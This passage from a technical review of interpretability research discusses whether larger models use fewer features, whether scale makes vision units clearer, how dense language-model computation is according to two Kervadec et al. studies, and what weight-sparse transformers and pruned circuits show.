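A language model rated 8,550 of 70,000 sampled pairs (12%) as clearly matching the combined meaning of their two features. Koromilas and colleagues also tested 27 combinations by adding the directions of both features to GPT-2's activations. This made the intended word more likely in 230 of 324 cases. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led GPT-2 to continue a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL".

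If features are multiplied together, the number of active features understates the complexity of the model's computation. For example, 64 active features can form 2,016 possible pairs and 41,664 possible triples. A description with few features can therefore involve many combinations, just as a score with few influential words can contain many interactions between them.

The improvement was smaller in larger models. Averaged over three types of autoencoder, it was 11.7 points for GPT-2 Small, 9.5 and 8.5 for the two Pythia models and 3.3 for Gemma-2-2B. One possible reason is that larger models have more separate features for compound ideas and rely less on combining simpler ones. But the models also differ in architecture and training data, and 16,384 features may be too few for the larger ones.

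### Whether scale makes vision networks easier to interpret

The most direct test of scale in traditional deep networks measures how well people understand individual units. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. This should be easy if the unit responds to one recognisable thing.

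Neither larger vision models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. If the training hypothesis held for individual neurons, one would expect larger and better-trained networks to have clearer units.

This finding can be consistent with the sparser representations that Gurnee and colleagues found in larger language models, because the two studies used different tests. Gurnee and colleagues started with a property and looked for the neurons that best detect it, while Zimmermann and colleagues started with a unit and examined what it responds to. A larger model could do better on the first test without improving on the second if it had a few neurons that detect French very well and thousands that are hard to interpret.

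The vision test may also make units look clearer than they are, because a unit's strongest responses can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron that responded to many unrelated phrases, even though 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". But this problem affects small and large models alike, so it does not obviously explain why scale made no difference.

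### Many features, few at a time

A larger model could represent many more features and still use only a few on each word. The geometry of superposition allows it easily. Suppose that features are random directions of length 1 in a space with *d* dimensions, and that *k* of them are active with a strength of 1. The active features then disturb the reading of any other feature by about

√(*k*/*d*)

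With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.11, small compared with the reading of about 1 for an active feature. The total number of features, *n*, does not appear in the formula. It matters only for the worst case, since a larger number of inactive features makes it likelier that one of them happens to resemble the active ones. The largest false reading is about

√(2*k* ln *n* / *d*)

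For a million features, this is 0.58, so a threshold could still separate most active features from inactive ones. If the width doubles to 8,192, the same worst case allows either 100 active features out of a million or 50 out of a trillion. The total number of features can grow much faster than the width, but the number active at once can grow only roughly in proportion to it.

This calculation describes what a model could store, and real features are neither random nor equally strong. The evidence from autoencoders fits it only loosely. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger models have more features in total, but their comparison kept the number of active features constant. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries grew from 1 million to 34 million features with fewer than 300 active, but all described the same model.

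To find out whether larger models also use more features at a time, researchers would have to allow each model the same loss of predictive ability and measure the fewest active features needed to stay within it. They could do this across the Pythia models, with dictionaries of several sizes. Testing randomly initialised copies as well would show how much of the result comes from the text alone.

Even if large and small models used the same small number of features on each word, the size hypothesis would remain open, because a single feature can be complex. Whether a text is in French may depend on hundreds of words, and whether it is ironic depends on how those words relate to each other. A large model that uses 50 features on each word would be sparse in features, but those features could still be more complex than the 50 that a small model uses.

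## How much of a language model's computation a prediction needs

Counts of active neurons or features leave out the operations that connect them. A model could use few features on each word and still need most of its connections to compute them. To measure how much computation a prediction needs, researchers switch off part of the model's computation and check how much the prediction changes. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, January 2026) described the computation of language models as generally dense, but *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, May 2026), by nearly the same authors, described it as pervasively sparse.

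### Graphs, traces and total variation distance

In each layer of a transformer, attention (split into parallel units called heads) and then the feed-forward block add to the list of numbers that represents each word:

*z* = *h* + Σ (what each head brings from each word)

*h*′ = *z* + MLP(*z*)

In the computation graph, each version of a word's list is a node and each term in these sums is an edge. A residual edge carries the list forward unchanged. An attention edge carries one head's contribution from one word to another, and a feed-forward edge carries the output of a whole feed-forward block for one word. For an input of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 6,302 nodes and about 5 million edges. More than 99% are attention edges, because every head has a separate edge for each pair of words.

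A trace is a subset of these edges. Researchers set the contributions of all other edges to zero, run the model and compare its predictions with those of the full model. Both studies used the total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σ |*P*(*w*) − *P̂*(*w*)|, summed over all words *w* in the vocabulary

Here *P* is the full model's probability for a word and *P̂* is the trace's. The distance is how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The following example assumes only three possible words.

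| Next word | Full model | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| row | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| path | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Distance from the full model | – | 0.40 | 0.12 |

For trace A, the distance is ½(0.40 + 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.40. Trace A keeps the right top word but loses nearly all of the model's uncertainty. Trace B is much closer to the full distribution, but its top word is wrong. So the share of the graph a prediction needs depends on whether "prediction" means the top word or all the probabilities.

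### From 30% of the graph to 0.1%

In the January study, Kervadec and colleagues analysed 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The error fell roughly linearly as the traces grew, with no point at which a small trace suddenly became good enough. For OLMo2-7B, traces with about 30% of the edges recovered at least the most likely word, but at most the top 20% of the probability mass.

They measured each input's density, which is the area under its curve of error against trace size. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the density is 0.5. The densities formed a bell-shaped distribution around middle values, with some inputs near 0.8.

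The May study covers ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely word, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Once a trace had recovered the top 10% of the probability mass, each additional equal share multiplied the number of edges needed by about the same factor, so the full distribution depends on a large part of the graph.

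When traces contained 0.1% of the graph, about 80% of their edges in Qwen3-14B came from early and early-middle layers, and the traces for two randomly chosen inputs shared about half of their components. Larger traces included more edges from later layers, mainly attention edges.

### What changed between the two studies

The size needed for the top word fell by a factor of about 300 between the two papers. Several parts of the procedure changed at once, but the choice of models cannot explain the drop because both papers include OLMo2-7B.

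| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Average input | 20 words | 40 words |
| Score of an edge | Size of the vector it carries | Size of the vector, divided by the total for all edges entering the same node |
| Search | Keep every connected edge above a threshold | Add the best available edge until a budget runs out |
| Levels tested | 15 thresholds | 26 sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of the graph |

Both searches begin at the node that produces the prediction and work backwards. The size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

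Normalising the scores matters because vectors often get larger in later layers. Suppose an early node receives vectors of sizes 2, 1 and 1, while a late node receives 40, 30 and 30. A threshold of 10 keeps all three late edges and none of the early ones. After normalisation, the early edges score 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and the late ones 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the most important early edge ranks first. If the top word depends mostly on early layers, a search using raw sizes may have to include many late edges before it reaches the early ones that matter.

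The new search rule probably contributed less. With the same scores, best-first search takes every available edge above a threshold before any edge below it, so every trace from a threshold search is a best-first trace of the same size. Fixed budgets do give more control over trace size, however. A single threshold produces traces of different sizes for different inputs, and averaging over these can blur a sudden drop in error.

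Input length also changes the percentages, because the number of attention edges grows roughly with the square of the length. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 217,000 edges for 20 tokens and about 844,000 for 40, so 844 edges would be 0.4% of the smaller graph and 0.1% of the larger one. This could explain a factor of about four, but not 300. Kervadec and colleagues did not change one part of the procedure at a time, so it remains uncertain how much each part contributed.

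A trace with 0.1% of the edges can contain a substantial part of the model's computation, because edges represent different amounts of arithmetic. In Qwen3-14B, the 0.1% trace was roughly 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% feed-forward edges. The same proportions in the 40-token example would give about 420 of 840,000 attention edges but 170 of 1,280 feed-forward edges, or 13%. Each feed-forward edge represents an entire feed-forward block, which has about 176 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B.

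### Why failing to find a small trace proves little

There are about 10<sup>2,900</sup> ways to choose 844 edges from 844,000, so nobody can test them all. Finding a good small trace shows that one exists, but a search can also miss one. Both papers acknowledge that better methods could find smaller traces, and the May paper describes its results as an upper bound on the size needed.

A poor search can make a sparse computation look dense. Suppose a node has three incoming edges with values 10, −10 and 1, so the correct total is 1. A search that adds the edges in order of magnitude gets running totals of 10, 0 and 1, and so keeps all three. A better search would keep only the last edge, which gives the correct total by itself.

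Showing that a computation is dense requires a lower bound on the size of any subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds such a bound by looking for sets of components whose removal spoils the prediction. A sufficient subgraph must contain at least one component from every such set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest collection that includes at least one from each.

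This argument relies on the assumption that adding components never makes a good subgraph worse. That assumption fails in the example with 10, −10 and 1. Removing any one edge changes the total, so the algorithm would treat all three as needed, although the third alone is enough. The method would also take a great deal of computation for large models. In the 40-token graph, testing the removal of each edge takes about 844,000 runs, and testing each pair takes about 356 billion.

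Kervadec and colleagues also tested whether the edges in their traces are necessary by removing those edges and leaving the rest of the graph intact. They kept the residual edges, since removing them would ruin the output. In the May study, removing very small traces had little effect, but removing traces of about 0.01% of the graph or more made the error very high. So the edges matter, but the test does not rule out other small traces that would work as well.

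A circuit can be enough to produce a prediction without being necessary for it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Fourteen of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the target word's probability. Removing the circuit reduced that probability at least fivefold for eleven prompts, but much of it remained for some prompts, which suggests that other neurons could produce the same prediction.

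### Inputs that need more computation

The two studies agree much more closely on which predictions need more computation. Both found higher density values when the model's next-word probabilities had higher entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The correlations were weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.28 in the January study and from 0.04 to 0.37 in the May study.

Some of the variation in how much computation a prediction needs may come from the distance measure. A trace that predicts only one word has an error of 0.05 if the full model gives that word a probability of 0.95, but an error of 0.95 if the full model divides its probability equally among 20 words, including that one.

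Rarer words also required more computation. In the May results, the correlation between density and the frequency of the most likely word was between −0.45 and −0.22, depending on the model. In January, Kervadec and colleagues had models continue 660 prompts by 30 tokens each, and density was again higher for rare words. With more context, density fell in three of the five models they tested this way and changed little in the other two.

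Inputs that needed more of one model's computation tended to need more of another's. When Kervadec and colleagues ranked the inputs by density in each model, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.48 in January and 0.52 in May. This suggests that part of the variation comes from the text. It could also reflect similar training data, since the inputs came from Wikipedia and most language models are trained on it.

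The agreement is easier to trust than the density values. The May paper says the area is calculated against the logarithm of trace size, but its formula uses the size itself. With that formula, the first 1% of the graph can add at most 0.01 to the area, so the measure would mostly reflect the slow refinement rather than the small traces that recover the top word.

### Whether larger models need a smaller share

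Neither paper reports a trend with model size. The models in the January paper range from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and all showed the same nearly linear pattern. The models in the May paper differ in size by only a factor of two.

Kervadec and colleagues concluded in May, from the correlations between models, that density is largely independent of architecture and parameter count. That doesn't follow, because the correlations compare how models rank inputs by density and ignore each model's average density. If one model needed exactly twice as many edges as another for every input, their rankings would still agree perfectly.

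An equal share of attention edges would not mean equal complexity, because larger models can have more edges. For the same input, Qwen3-14B (40 layers of 40 heads) has about 39% more than Qwen3-8B (36 layers of 32 heads), so it would use more edges if both needed 0.1%. Testing the size hypothesis this way would require comparing models within one family at the same error and reporting both the number and the share of edges each needs. Neither study includes a traditional deep network, so they cannot show whether language models need a smaller share of their computation than earlier networks did.

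### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to build sparsity into a model from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

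They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits are much more detailed than traces, since a node is a single neuron or channel (one number in the model's internal lists) and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The researchers used a program to learn which nodes to keep by minimising both the circuit's error and its size, and fixed the other nodes at their average values.

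The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects any opening quote, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and the second to copy its type.

The method of counting probably explains some of the 16-fold difference. The program removes nodes and then counts every nonzero weight between those that remain. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if most hardly matter. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three language tasks but counted nodes instead. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models had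 smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Gao and colleagues also measured how sparsity affects capability, meaning how well a model predicts code.

| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

Larger models therefore achieved a better balance between capability and simplicity, but a model can be made larger in two ways. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed leaves each neuron with fewer connections and makes the circuits simpler. Adding nonzero weights at a fixed width improves the model's predictions but makes the circuits larger, which is closer to what the size hypothesis predicts. The effect of more training text goes against the training hypothesis, at least for these small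 models and this measure.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect models trained this way to be as capable as the best dense ones.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

A hard enough search for a small circuit may find one that does not reflect how the full model works. Drori showed this with a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

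This can happen with the edges whose values are 10, −10 and 1. Keeping only the edge with value 1 gives the right answer, but the full model also computes the 10 and −10, which cancel here but may matter for other inputs. In Drori's experiments, some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning. Repeated searches also found different circuits, many of which failed on a variation of the task that the full model usually got right.

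One cause was the rescaling step in the model's normalisation layers. After pruning, the remaining signals are weaker, so this step amplifies them more than in the full model. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

Kervadec and colleagues set removed edges to zero, as Drori did with nodes, so similar effects could make their traces look smaller than they should. However, they chose edges by vector size and did not optimise the traces to reproduce the output, so their method had less opportunity to exploit accidental cancellations.

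### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

The weight-sparse models show that a transformer can perform simple tasks with few connections, but they do not show that ordinary transformers do so. Ordinary training does not force weights to be zero, and the dense models in this comparison had much larger circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in dense ones.

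The difference might come from how researchers describe the computation. According to the idea of superposition, a dense model approximates a larger, sparser network, so its computation could be sparse in units that researchers have not identified. How sparse the computation appears depends on the basis, as it does for word interactions. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions using ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those using sparse autoencoders.

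Gao and colleagues found some signs that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. The same tokens tended to be hard for both. In one sparse model, the circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar capability.

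They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that dense models represent some of the same information as sparse ones, but the experiments cover only two simple tasks in a four-layer model.
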